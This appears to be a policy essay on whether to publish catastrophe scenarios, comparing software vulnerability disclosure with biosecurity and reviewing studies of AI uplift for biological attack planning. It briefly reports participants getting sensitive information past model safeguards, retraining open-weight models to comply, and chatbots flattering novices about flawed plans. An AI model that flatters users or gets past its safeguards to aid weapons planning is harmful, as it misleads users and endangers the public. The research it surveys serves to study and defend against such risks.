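Suppose 10 of every 100 alarming findings are false alarms. If half of the false alarms become famous, because a refutation makes a good story, but only a tenth of the real dangers do, the public will hear about 5 false alarms and 9 real dangers. False alarms would then make up 36% of the famous cases but only 10% of all cases.

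The bias could also run the other way, because secrecy can hide false alarms. If Arnon had told nobody about toxin H and left it in a freezer, he might still believe that it was untreatable, and no one would have counted it as a false alarm. David Relman, who wrote an editorial on the toxin papers, imagined that researchers had quietly withheld dangerous results "not infrequently". Lewis and colleagues mention stories of scientists who threw out their virus stocks after a worrying result. This may have prevented a disaster in some cases, but some of the discarded viruses may have been harmless.

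The harm from publishing is just as hard to measure. Journals printed the milk, mousepox, H5N1 and horsepox papers with their details intact. Even if each paper had a 1% chance of eventually helping someone cause a catastrophe, which would be a terrible risk, there would be a 96% chance that none of them did. A long record of harmless publications would be more informative, but only if someone had listed the findings before knowing whether they led to harm.

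## Does the disclosure practice of computer security carry over?

People who find flaws in software have a routine for deciding who should hear about a danger first. They report thousands of flaws a year, so they have had far more practice at this than biology journals, which improvised each time an alarming finding arrived. But the routine depends on conditions that catastrophe plans often don't meet.

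### Two slogans and a deadline

Supporters of full disclosure want to publish a flaw at once, so that users can protect themselves and the software's maker has to fix it. Supporters of secrecy reply that this helps attackers. The legal scholar Swire (2004) matched each side with a slogan in *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, a message to the Full Disclosure mailing list. Computer experts say there is "no security through obscurity", while soldiers and spies say "loose lips sink ships".

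The compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately, the maker confirms the flaw and writes a patch (a repair to the code), and the finder publishes the details later. A deadline keeps the maker from putting off the repair indefinitely. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days. If the maker releases a patch within that time, the team publishes the details 30 days after the release. Otherwise it publishes them at the deadline.

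In July 2025, Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero also publishes a notice within about a week of reporting a flaw. *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (Schneier, 2025) says that the notice names the maker and the product and gives the deadline. Schneier had mixed feelings about the change. The notice creates a small attention hazard, but attackers learn little from it because a large program has so many places to look for a flaw. By contrast, a notice that somebody had found a way to poison the milk supply would give away most of the idea.

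The routine worked well in a recent case involving curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of phones, cars and computers. On 15 September 2026, Luna Tong of the AI company Anthropic reported a serious flaw in curl that she had found with the company's scanning tool. curl's security team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. Stenberg (2026), curl's lead developer, told the public that a fix was coming but withheld all details, and planned to warn software distributors and paying customers early. After the fix came out on 14 October, he explained the flaw in full, including why attackers would find it extremely hard to exploit.

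That last step is the one a biologist would envy. Once users had a fix, Stenberg could tell them exactly how worried to be.

### Swire's model

*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) asks when disclosure helps security and when secrecy does. In the model, disclosure helps more when attackers already know the weakness, when they can probe repeatedly and learn from each attempt, and when defenders can act on the news. Software usually meets these conditions. A minefield doesn't, because an army that publishes a map of its mines learns little from outsiders and helps the enemy avoid them. *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) notes that the model uses only ratings of "high" and "low", not numbers.

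Secrecy protects a weakness much less when an attacker can make many attempts. Suppose each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of revealing the weakness. Someone who can test a program 10,000 times at home will almost certainly find it. Someone limited to three attempts has a 0.3% chance, so secrecy gives nearly complete protection against them.

Whether the model supports disclosing a catastrophe scenario depends on the level of detail. Attackers already know the common families of scenarios, so keeping quiet about those achieves little. They may not know an unusual pathway, and they can't make thousands of attempts, because each one costs money and risks arrest. Whether defenders can act varies from plan to plan. Under the model, it is therefore better to discuss families openly and be much more careful with pathways.

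It also applies to the problem with corrections. A fatal flaw in an attacker's plan can stop the attack if the attacker hasn't noticed it, and publishing the flaw helps the attacker avoid it.

Byrden (2004), in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, objected that Swire treated disclosure as all or nothing, when supporters of disclosure don't want to reveal everything. The objection is fair and applies equally to scenario authors.

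On the Full Disclosure mailing list, Dave Aitel of the security company Immunity rejected Swire's claim that computer and physical security don't necessarily differ. He argued that people notice if someone steals their chair but may not notice if someone hacks their computer. He also thought the paper was harmful enough that Swire should consider not publishing it. His distinction is useful because an unnoticed attacker can keep learning while the defenders learn nothing. People might not notice the preparations for a biological attack, even though they would eventually notice the attack itself.

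### What false claims cost

The routine also assumes that someone has time to check whether a reported flaw is real. From April 2019 the curl project paid bounties to people who found vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg, the programme uncovered 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost over $100,000. Then chatbots made it easy to write a convincing report about a flaw that didn't exist, and the project received a large number of these reports during 2025.

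A false report takes minutes to produce, but an expert may need hours to refute it. Stenberg tried three measures against such reports, according to LWN, a news site about free software. He made reporters declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. He also shamed some of them publicly, which helped a little. The project ended the bounty on 31 January 2026.

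The junk then largely disappeared, but the end of the bounty may not be the reason. In mid-February, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, wrote that fewer reports were arriving but some were still junk. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, wrote that by April reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate and about 15–16% described real vulnerabilities, at least as large a share as before the AI flood. When someone asked what curl had changed, Stenberg, posting as bagder (2026), replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

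The team's workload did not fall when the reports improved. About 15% of reports identify a vulnerability, so the team still examines six or seven for each one it finds, though many of the others identify ordinary bugs. Later in 2026, more than one report was arriving each day, and Stenberg was spending almost all his working time on them. The project accepted no vulnerability reports in July so that its developers could rest.

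Some people also contest a refutation. Stenberg (2026), in *a CVE dispute*, describes a reporter who appealed after curl rejected his claim. MITRE, the organisation that oversees the public register of vulnerabilities, upheld the rejection in June. The bug was real, but only an attacker who already had privileges on the victim's machine could exploit it. Many catastrophe scenarios probably have the same weakness, because they start with an attacker who already has most of what the attack requires, but no comparable body hears appeals about them.

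On 26 October, the curl project began asking people to report minor and moderate vulnerabilities in public, and only those it rates high or critical in private. Stenberg hopes that outsiders will help judge the claims and check the fixes. He concedes that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit the flaws, so he limits the policy to less serious ones. Exhaustion forced the project to pool knowledge in public, which is tolerable because the worst case is bad but limited.

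Reviewers of catastrophe scenarios couldn't copy that policy for the plans that matter most. If chatbots produced 200 plausible plans and a specialist needed four hours to assess each one, the reviews would take 800 hours, or 20 weeks of full-time work. Few people have the right knowledge, and most of them already have jobs.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased AI model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The project aimed to let defenders find the flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. It was coordinated disclosure on a much larger scale, since Anthropic withheld the tool as well as the details of the flaws it found.

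Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in their own and other important software. Anthropic had separately used its model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated as high or critical. They judged 1,587 of them real, but only 1,094 as serious as the model had estimated. The model therefore overrated a real flaw about three times as often as it reported one that wasn't real (493 against 165). Scenario authors may well make the same kind of mistake and describe an attack that is possible but much less deadly than they think.

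curl's own experience was less flattering to the model. In Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, the report on curl listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours, his team accepted one, of low severity. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already covered, and the last was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing, although he thought AI tools in general were far better at this work than older ones. Five findings in one heavily tested program say little about the model's accuracy elsewhere.

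They also revealed little about how many flaws remained in curl. SecurityWeek reported a batch of further vulnerabilities in curl soon afterwards, and Tong found the serious one in September. The May scan must have missed that flaw, unless it entered the code over the summer. A single review that finds almost nothing is weak evidence that few flaws remain, even when the reviewer is good and the code is open for inspection.

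The bigger problem was the queue. By 2 November, the totals published by Anthropic (2026) for all its models were as follows.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate vulnerabilities | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's developers | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 629 |

More than half of the reports were sent to developers without outside review, sometimes at the developers' request. Only 12% of reported findings had a known patch. The true share of patched findings is probably higher, because some developers fix flaws without saying so and others had only just received their reports. But several developers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

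Waiting for the usual 90-day deadline is dangerous if attackers can find the same flaws with similar tools, but publishing at the deadline is also dangerous if an overworked volunteer hasn't been able to write a patch by then.

Scenario authors could usefully borrow one part of Anthropic's procedure. For each finding it reports or plans to report, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the text. Recovering a detailed text from its hash is impractical, but once the text is public, anyone can check that the two match. An author who published a hash of a scenario could later prove that they had written it by that date. This would settle who thought of the plan first, but not whether the plan would have worked.

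### What nobody can test or patch

Stenberg asks people who report a flaw to include a "reproducer", a small program that triggers it. A developer can run the reproducer on a spare machine to check the claim. AI tools now write good reproducers, which is partly why AI-written reports have become worth reading. A person with a plan for a pandemic can't supply anything like a reproducer. Specialists may be able to test some steps harmlessly, but testing the whole plan would mean carrying it out, and testing the dangerous steps could amount to weapons research.

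Patching differs just as much. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) treats software as the favourable case because developers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers can install it automatically. The paper contrasts this with viruses that resist vaccines, and with nuclear weapons, against which no adequate protection exists.

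They also describe a researcher with a background in computer security who, in 2003, published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. In computer security, publishing a weakness usually gets it fixed, but fixing this one meant replacing locks by hand all over the world.

The contrast with software is real but slightly overstated, because even a perfect patch may take years to reach everyone. A large American power company once asked curl's developers to update an old copy of their code on its machines. The developers couldn't, because another company's application had installed the copy, and only whoever built it could safely replace it.

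Shevlane and Dafoe discussed whether to publish AI research after OpenAI delayed releasing its full GPT-2 language model in 2019 for fear of misuse. OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, and its critics used the same field to argue against the delay. Two master's students at Brown University copied the model to show that holding it back was futile, and one of them pointed out that software researchers often wait only about a month before disclosing a flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe replied that a delay suited to patching code may not suit a weakness in how people live. For example, criminals had used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software update can stop people from relying on voices to recognise each other.

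They tentatively concluded that publication has less security value in AI research than in computer security, and that in a significant share of cases it would do more harm than good. This is an informed judgement based on a framework and examples rather than measurements, but it is still a good reason not to assume that a rule that works for software will work elsewhere.

Two of their points apply especially well to catastrophe scenarios. They say the attackers who gain most from a publication are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. When the published plan has a fatal flaw, this zone shifts towards the well-funded groups best able to repair the plan.

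They also point out that basic facts about the size of a nuclear explosion and the danger of fallout help people build better bunkers, whereas a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't. A hospital preparing for an attack needs to know how many patients to expect and how to treat them, but not how the attacker obtained the germ. An author can often publish the consequences of a scenario and leave out the method.

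### Defences built in advance

But society can patch some of its weaknesses, given enough warning. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that many misuses of AI will have some technical, institutional or behavioural solution. A company can tell its staff to call back on a known number before sending money, even if the caller's voice is convincing. Dairies strengthened their safeguards before Wein's paper appeared. Most of the biological defences that Barak recommends would help against many germs, including natural ones.

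This is a strong argument for building defences but a weaker one for publishing pathways. The details of a pathway are useful mainly when they show that a particular safeguard is missing, and the people who could add that safeguard need the details far more than the public does. Public pressure may still be necessary if those people ignore the warning, but an author can often create it by describing the missing safeguard without the rest of the plan.

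Finding the right people to warn is harder than in software, where most products have somebody responsible for the code. If a plan combines biology, transport and computing, several agencies may each be responsible for part of it, with none responsible for the whole. An author who can identify someone able to fix the weakness can follow coordinated disclosure up to the point of warning that person privately.

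The deadline is much harder to copy. If a software company ignores a report for 90 days, publication exposes its customers to some risk, but it also gets the flaw fixed and makes the next company answer faster. Publishing a workable plan for causing a pandemic because a health ministry missed the same deadline would endanger people who have no connection to the ministry. It would be safer to require the author to take the warning to another authority when the deadline passes, instead of publishing the plan.

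## How viable are AI-assisted plans, and can AI supply the missing corrections?

Al-Qaeda's leaders knew they needed an expert to make their biological weapons programme work, but they couldn't recruit a good enough one. If a chatbot could do that expert's job, a flawed plan would be much less safe to publish. Since 2023, researchers have been trying to measure how close AI is to this. Language models now outscore most specialists on some written tests, but in the largest laboratory trial so far, novices who used them did about as badly as novices who didn't.

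### An hour with a chatbot

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test, a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Three small groups without scientific training had an hour to find out whether chatbots, including GPT-4, would help them cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate viruses and outlined how someone might obtain them. Soice and colleagues concluded that as soon as scientists had credibly identified a virus as capable of causing a pandemic, language models would make it widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training.

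They published partly because they thought the plans would fail. They judged the risk tolerable because the viruses within an amateur's reach were unlikely to cause a pandemic, even if released on purpose. The paper's explanation of this helped readers see that the danger wasn't immediate. But the paper also corrected the plans by mentioning an obstacle that the chatbots had overlooked.

*Propaganda or Science*, a critical essay from late 2023, points out that the exercise had no control group of similar students looking for the same information with a search engine, so it couldn't show that the chatbots made any difference. The critic found most of the alarming material with a handful of searches. Policy papers cited the exercise anyway. When the critic followed one paper's references on biological weapons, a surprising number led back to the exercise, so counting the references would have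 greatly overstated the evidence.

The critic also argued that information may not be the main obstacle, and that if ignorance accounts for only 0.1% of the difficulty of making a weapon, a chatbot can remove only that 0.1%. This is misleading because an attacker has to complete every step, so the chances multiply. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of getting the information right and then a one in 1,000 chance of managing the physical work. A chatbot that always supplied the right information would make success ten times as likely, even though the physical work is much harder. The attacker would still fail 999 times in 1,000, so the critic was right that physical obstacles can keep the danger small.

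Several people who replied to the essay agreed that the evidence about existing models was weak, but worried about later ones. One commenter who favoured letting anyone download AI models still thought "AI isn't useful for making bioweapons" would be a losing argument, because AI was becoming useful for so many other things.

### How good were the plans?

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), by Mouton, Lucas and Guest for the American research organisation RAND, compared biological attack plans written with and without a language model. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan. Four teams had only the internet, while the other eight also had one of two unnamed language models from the summer of 2023.

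Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans from 1 (catastrophic flaws) to 9 (flawless). Mouton and colleagues combined the biological and operational scores into a single viability score.

| Resources | Teams | Average viability score |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 3.52 |
| Internet and model A | 4 | 3.64 |
| Internet and model B | 4 | 2.96 |
| Internet and either model | 8 | 3.30 |

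The teams with a model did slightly worse, but the 0.22-point difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). The study was too small to detect a difference much smaller than a full point. Model A also refused many detailed questions, so the result is weak evidence of what an unrestricted model could have done.

The low scores are more informative than the difference between them. On RAND's scale, 3 means that a plan has significant flaws and needs substantial revision. A satisfactory plan scores at least 7, and no plan came close to that. The teams were experienced researchers, and the experts judged only the planning, not the laboratory work that would have to follow. This is probably the best direct evidence that people who try to plan a biological attack, with or without a chatbot, usually produce plans that wouldn't work.

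But the RAND study doesn't show that every such plan would fail. Including those from three extra teams that RAND added, the experts saw 15 plans. Even if those were a random sample, 15 failures couldn't confidently rule out a success rate of 18%. To be confident that ten such plans would all fail, we would need to know that the rate was about 0.5% or lower. A state laboratory or a trained insider would also presumably produce better plans than these.

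One RAND team made the same kind of mistake as the three analysts. The team, which had access to model A, scored 4.5 for operations but only 1.25 for biology because it had designed its operation around incorrect biological assumptions. RAND had suggested that each team include someone with relevant experience in biology. If this team included such a person, neither that person nor the model stopped the others from building on the error.

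The scoring exercise also tested the effect of pooling the experts' knowledge. The experts first scored the plans on their own and then met for two days. For each plan, the expert who had given the lowest score explained their reasoning, followed by the expert who had given the highest, and the others added points nobody had raised. This is a sensible way to bring out what only one person knows. Scores fell by more than half a point on average, which suggests that the experts learned of flaws they had missed. The speaking order may also have lowered the scores, since everyone heard the harshest critic first.

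The highest score, 5.24, went to one of the extra teams, whose members knew a lot about language models but had no background in biology or military operations. They succeeded mainly by reading published research carefully, not by using the model. Their team also joined late, and its plan didn't go through the meeting that had lowered everyone else's score. Two other extra teams had a model but little experience of biology or AI, and their plans came last and third from last, so a chatbot in 2023 evidently couldn't make up for a weak team. Walsh (2024) highlighted RAND's conclusion that a team's membership seemed to matter more than its access to a model.

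Other early studies reached similar results. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed four studies of "uplift", which is how much more people can do with AI than with other available resources. An OpenAI study of 100 people found no statistically significant uplift from GPT-4, and Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 without giving full details. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. But three of the four studies involved the same contractor, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

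### Better than virologists on paper

In spring 2025 SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, introduced the Virology Capabilities Test. It asks about problems that arise in specialised laboratory work, and test-takers must pick every correct statement from a list. According to a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, the leading model got 43.8% of the questions right, compared with 22.1% for virologists answering questions in their own specialities.

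OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of the virologists on the test. Transformer's February 2026 article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that this shocked the researchers who had designed the test, because they had meant it to capture practical experience. One of them, Jasper Götting, came to think that people call some knowledge tacit only because they need years of practice to keep so many scattered details in mind. If he is right, some of what specialists learn in the lab is available in print to any reader with a good enough memory.

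The virologists could search the internet but couldn't consult colleagues. If each had an independent 22.1% chance of answering a question correctly, at least one of three would get it right 53% of the time, and at least one of ten 92% of the time. By this crude measure, o3 scored between a group of two virologists and a group of three. The calculation overstates how well a group would do, since its members would probably miss many of the same hard questions and would still have to recognise the right answer. Even so, the test doesn't show that a model knows more than a group of specialists. But most attackers have no virologist to ask, so a model that is right less than half the time could still be valuable to them.

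*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) later tested whether novices could use this knowledge. Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave eight sets of computer-based tasks to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Some tasks took up to 13 hours. The novices used either the internet alone or the internet and several language models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4.

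Novices with the models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Those with the models also beat experts on three of the four task sets for which Zhang and colleagues had experts' scores. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

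The models often did better alone than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the models' best answers. An attacker with a flawed plan could have the same problem, because a model can't correct a mistake that the attacker never thinks to mention.

Some of this knowledge is also in models that companies cannot monitor. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) introduces an open-weight model, which people can download and run themselves. The company reports that Beam is among the highest scorers on the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test and that it refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, but someone with their own copy can try to retrain it to comply. Chan and colleagues describe a related case in which researchers retrained a genetics model on data about human viruses that its developers had excluded. The model gained a modest ability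 of the kind the exclusion was meant to prevent.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested people on laboratory work itself rather than on questions about it. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers trained them in safety and in using language models, but not in laboratory technique, and left them to work out which materials to use.

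Half the participants had only the internet. The other half also had the best models then available from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, with the safety filters switched off. GPT-5 became available to them partway through the study. Four of the 77 participants with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

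The trial included o3, which outscored 94% of virologists on the virology test, but none of the models noticeably helped beginners finish the work. In both groups, participants most often named YouTube as their most helpful resource. When a task required choosing the right pieces of DNA, the models frequently gave wrong answers. People who used the models requested materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones.

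Even so, the trial doesn't show that the models were useless. So few people finished that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant, and a larger share of that group reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Across all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range fits a modest benefit, no benefit or a small hindrance, but makes a very large benefit unlikely.

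Subject specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of people with AI models and 12% of those without would complete the core tasks. The first prediction was about five times the actual figure, and the second was nearly twice the actual figure. This supports the suspicion that knowledgeable people overrate complicated plans, especially those involving AI. But the trial's planners had also expected novices to find growing human cells hard because it depends on tacit knowledge, and more than half of the people without AI managed it. So a reviewer who calls a step impossible for amateurs can also be wrong.

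The real work would be harder than the trial in several ways. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the tasks and didn't ask anyone to combine them into one continuous project. But a determined attacker could work for longer than eight weeks, recruit a partner with experience or use a newer model.

### Finding one flaw or all of them

A model trained on a wide range of writing about biology, software and shipping might have spotted the flaws in all three analysts' plans. It also wouldn't have needed colleagues to share what they knew, which many groups in the earlier experiments failed to do. When a plan's flaw has been published, but only in a field its author doesn't read, a good model could remove much of the protection that came from experts not talking to each other.

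Defenders could use the same ability to refute plans, and their job is easier because they need to find only one fatal flaw, while an attacker has to find every one before the plan can work. If a plan has several fatal flaws and a model has the same independent chance of spotting each, the model is more likely to spot at least one than to spot them all.

| Fatal flaws in the plan | Weaker model (spots 40%): finds at least one | Weaker model: finds all | Stronger model (spots 80%): finds at least one | Stronger model: finds all |
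|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 78% | 6% | 99% | 51% |
| 5 | 92% | 1% | over 99.9% | 33% |

If the plan has five flaws, the weaker model is very useful to a defender but almost useless to an attacker. Replacing it with the stronger model raises the defender's chance from 92% to nearly 100% and multiplies the attacker's by 32. So an improving model may help mainly with refutation at first and with repair later, although a plan with a single flaw has no early period in which the model mainly helps defenders.

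The danger is smaller than these numbers suggest, because an attacker who learns of a flaw may be unable to fix it. For example, a model may correctly identify a step that takes years of practice the attacker doesn't have. Models also report flaws that don't exist, as curl's developers discovered, and an attacker who can't safely test the plan may abandon a sound step or make it worse by trying to fix it. A model trained only on public text also won't account for unpublished safeguards, like the ones dairies had added before Wein wrote his paper.

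A chatbot can also strengthen a false belief that a plan is viable. When Google and Anthropic had experts try to get help with biological threats from Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the models generally sped up research for experts but confused novices. According to Transformer, this was partly because the models flattered their users and showed poor strategic judgement. A frightened author who asks such a model whether a plan would work may get praise for the plan's ingenuity when a specialist would immediately see that it was hopeless.

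None of these studies gave a model a flawed plan and measured how often it found the fatal flaw. RAND had 15 plans and experts' reasons for thinking they would fail, which is most of what such a test would need. But testing whether the model could also repair the plans might produce better plans for a biological attack, so researchers have good reason to be careful with that part.

### What developers and biologists conclude

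AI companies became more cautious about biological risk during 2025. In December OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with the stronger protections it uses for models that might help people make biological weapons. Anthropic didn't think the model needed the next level of protection, but said it was unsure how uplift on a test relates to uplift in the real world, partly because it has limited access to information about actual threats.

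These warnings are compatible with the laboratory trial. A company has to choose its safeguards before it releases a model, while a trial like Hong's takes months to run and analyse. By the time Hong and colleagues published their results, the companies had moved on to newer models. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released more capable models since making their statements, so neither statement is a reliable guide to what the best models can do now.

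Many biologists still see physical work as the main barrier. Chan and colleagues conclude in their September 2026 review that AI helps mainly with digital tasks, and that tacit knowledge and physical execution remain substantial obstacles. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University pointed out that there have been too few biological attacks to tell whether lack of knowledge is what stops people. The database that RAND consulted lists 36 biological attacks among more than 200,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, and at least half of the 36 killed nobody.

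Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think this emphasis on tacit knowledge creates a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They argue that much of what makes such a project succeed can be put into words, so a language model can explain it. The example shows that practical chemistry won't stop every determined amateur. But Brent and McKelvey chose a case that succeeded, and it involved an explosive, so it is weak evidence of how often amateurs would succeed in making a biological weapon.

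Machines may also do some of the manual work. Chan and colleagues describe an AI-controlled robot that grew cells about as well as people do by hand. Hong's participants spent weeks on the same kind of work. An attacker would still need access to such a machine, and laboratories that rent them out could check customers' identities and requests.

Logistics may be a weaker barrier than laboratory skill. An attacker also has to acquire materials without attracting attention and deliver the weapon effectively, which Aum Shinrikyo failed to do even with a working nerve agent. Götting told Transformer that researchers understand this side of the problem less well because most AI tests concentrate on the laboratory. RAND's scores are slight evidence that models might help with logistics. Teams with model A averaged 3.94 for operations, compared with 3.06 for teams with only the internet, although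 the model A teams scored half a point lower for biology. With so few teams, the operational advantage could easily be luck (p = 0.14), but it appeared in three of the four scenarios, even though the model dated from 2023 and often refused to answer.

AI's corrections would probably be most useful to people who already have some of the skills an attack requires. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may fail to notice when a model is wrong or not know what to ask next. A trained virologist with a grievance would have less trouble with both, and might need help only with the parts of the plan outside virology.

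## How are the arguments for openness and for silence weighed?

People who worry about biological attacks have no trial results to consult when a particular plan turns up, so they have mostly had to rely on argument. Much of the written debate comes from effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and funds work on preventing pandemics. Supporters of openness and of silence disagree about how dangerous it is to describe a threat in general terms and how badly secrecy damages people's judgement of the risk.

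### Open strategy, secret methods

One essay on the movement's online forum proposed a compromise in which people would openly discuss which catastrophes are possible and how to prevent them, but withhold technical knowledge such as the genome of a dangerous virus. The essayist reasoned that a public list of dangers helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders need the full list while an attacker needs the technical knowledge for only one danger.

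The essayist also argued that people can't compare risks if each closed group knows only its own. In the essayist's view, people overestimate the danger from asteroids, which they discuss freely, and underestimate the danger from biology, which they don't. Secrecy could just as easily make people overestimate a danger, because outsiders may assume that anyone keeping a secret knows something terrible. Either way, a funder can't choose well between two dangers after hearing the details of only one.

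Some of the advice applies to plans that may not work. Someone who thinks of a danger outside their own field in a day should expect specialists to find it trivial or unthreatening. The essayist suggested searching online to see whether the idea is already public, then asking one respected scientist whether it is dangerous. But an idea that specialists find trivial may still be dangerous, and one scientist may not know the field that explains why the plan would fail.

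A biosecurity researcher replied that a typical criminal is not a mastermind and may learn something from a remark that an expert would find obvious. Sometimes the general idea is most of the danger, because seeing that something could be misused is harder than working out how. The researcher added that nobody can take back a disclosure, and that in biology the people who can reduce a given risk are usually few and easy to identify, so telling them first gets most of the benefit with much less danger.

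That last argument is the strongest, but it applies better to strengthening defences than to checking whether a plan would work. The people who can strengthen a defence may be easy to identify, but the person who knows why a plan would fail may be someone few virologists would think to ask, such as the dairy industry's lawyer.

Other readers saw problems with silence. One reader, who was promoting small, independent supplies of power, food and water, asked how to win support without mentioning the disasters they would protect against. The same reader noted that silence can have irreversible effects too. If someone had persuaded the designers of the programming language C to make it more secure at the start, the world wouldn't now depend on so much insecure code. The reader admitted that this seemed less relevant to biology.

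Another reader said the reply had made them more cautious, but found it strange that it seemed to assume an amateur futurist could think of a dozen ways to destroy the world while a hostile state's professional scientists had to search obscure forums for ideas. This is a good objection if the attacker is a state, but the researcher was also worried about much less capable people.

### Taking the threat on trust

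A 2023 forum post said that caution had led junior people in the movement's biosecurity work to defer to conclusions they couldn't examine. According to the post, senior people disagreed about what was too dangerous to discuss and had little time to explain their reasoning one to one. A researcher who commented on a draft complained of a "gospel" of approved projects and was tired of newcomers asking whether they worked on protective equipment or ultraviolet light.

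The post used protective equipment as an example of why this matters. Powered respirators for 1% of the world's population, at $500 each, would cost $40 billion. They would last about five years, so the cost would be $8 billion a year, excluding storage. A government would want to know which threats justify that expense and why cheaper masks wouldn't be enough. Advocates who think it is too dangerous to answer are asking officials to spend a great deal of money on trust.

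Deference also makes agreement weaker evidence, since ten people may believe in a threat that only one of them has assessed.

The post relied on anecdotes and anonymous remarks, so it can't show how common the problem was. A grantmaker who replied thought that much of the secrecy had ordinary causes, such as lack of time, relationships with donors and public relations. The field could fix those more easily and without revealing anything dangerous.

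Crawford, Adamson and Ladish compare the risks of secrecy with those of sharing, and give an example of a casual conversation that exposed a danger. In 1972 a graduate student told other students that her laboratory might use a virus to put bacterial DNA into mammalian cells. Another scientist then reminded her supervisor that the virus was known to cause tumours in small animals. The laboratory hadn't fully thought through the danger until someone outside it heard about the work. A similar conversation could expose a fatal flaw in a plan.

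The philosopher David Thorstad ran into this secrecy as an outsider. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimated a one in 30 chance that an engineered pandemic would permanently ruin humanity's future by 2100. Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks*, wrote that he had struggled to get effective altruists to tell him what the threat was supposed to be. He turned instead to experts' reasons for doubt and to Ord's published case. He found that Ord's case consisted mainly of familiar facts about laboratory leaks, the Soviet weapons programme and Aum Shinrikyo, none of which explained how anyone would get from an ordinary disaster to one that humanity could never recover from.

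Commenters replied that amateur biology in 2085 might be far more dangerous than in 2023, and that nobody could have empirical evidence of that yet. This is true, but it isn't a reason to prefer an estimate of one in 30 to one in 3,000.

Thorstad couldn't tell whether the missing argument was secret or didn't exist. Suppose he initially saw a 50% chance that insiders had a good one. Hearing nothing should lower that to only 47% if they would hide a good argument 90% of the time, but to 9% if they would hide it 10% of the time. So a habit of secrecy protects a bad argument almost as well as a good one, and a sceptic's failure to find the argument is weak evidence about whether the danger is real.

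### Rules for beginners

Bakerlee and Alexanian argue for saying less in *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*. A May 2024 version, written for people taking an introductory course on pandemics, advises them to use well-known historical examples instead of brainstorming new ways to cause harm, and to consult others before publishing. If 24 people think of a dangerous idea and keep quiet, the 25th can still release it.

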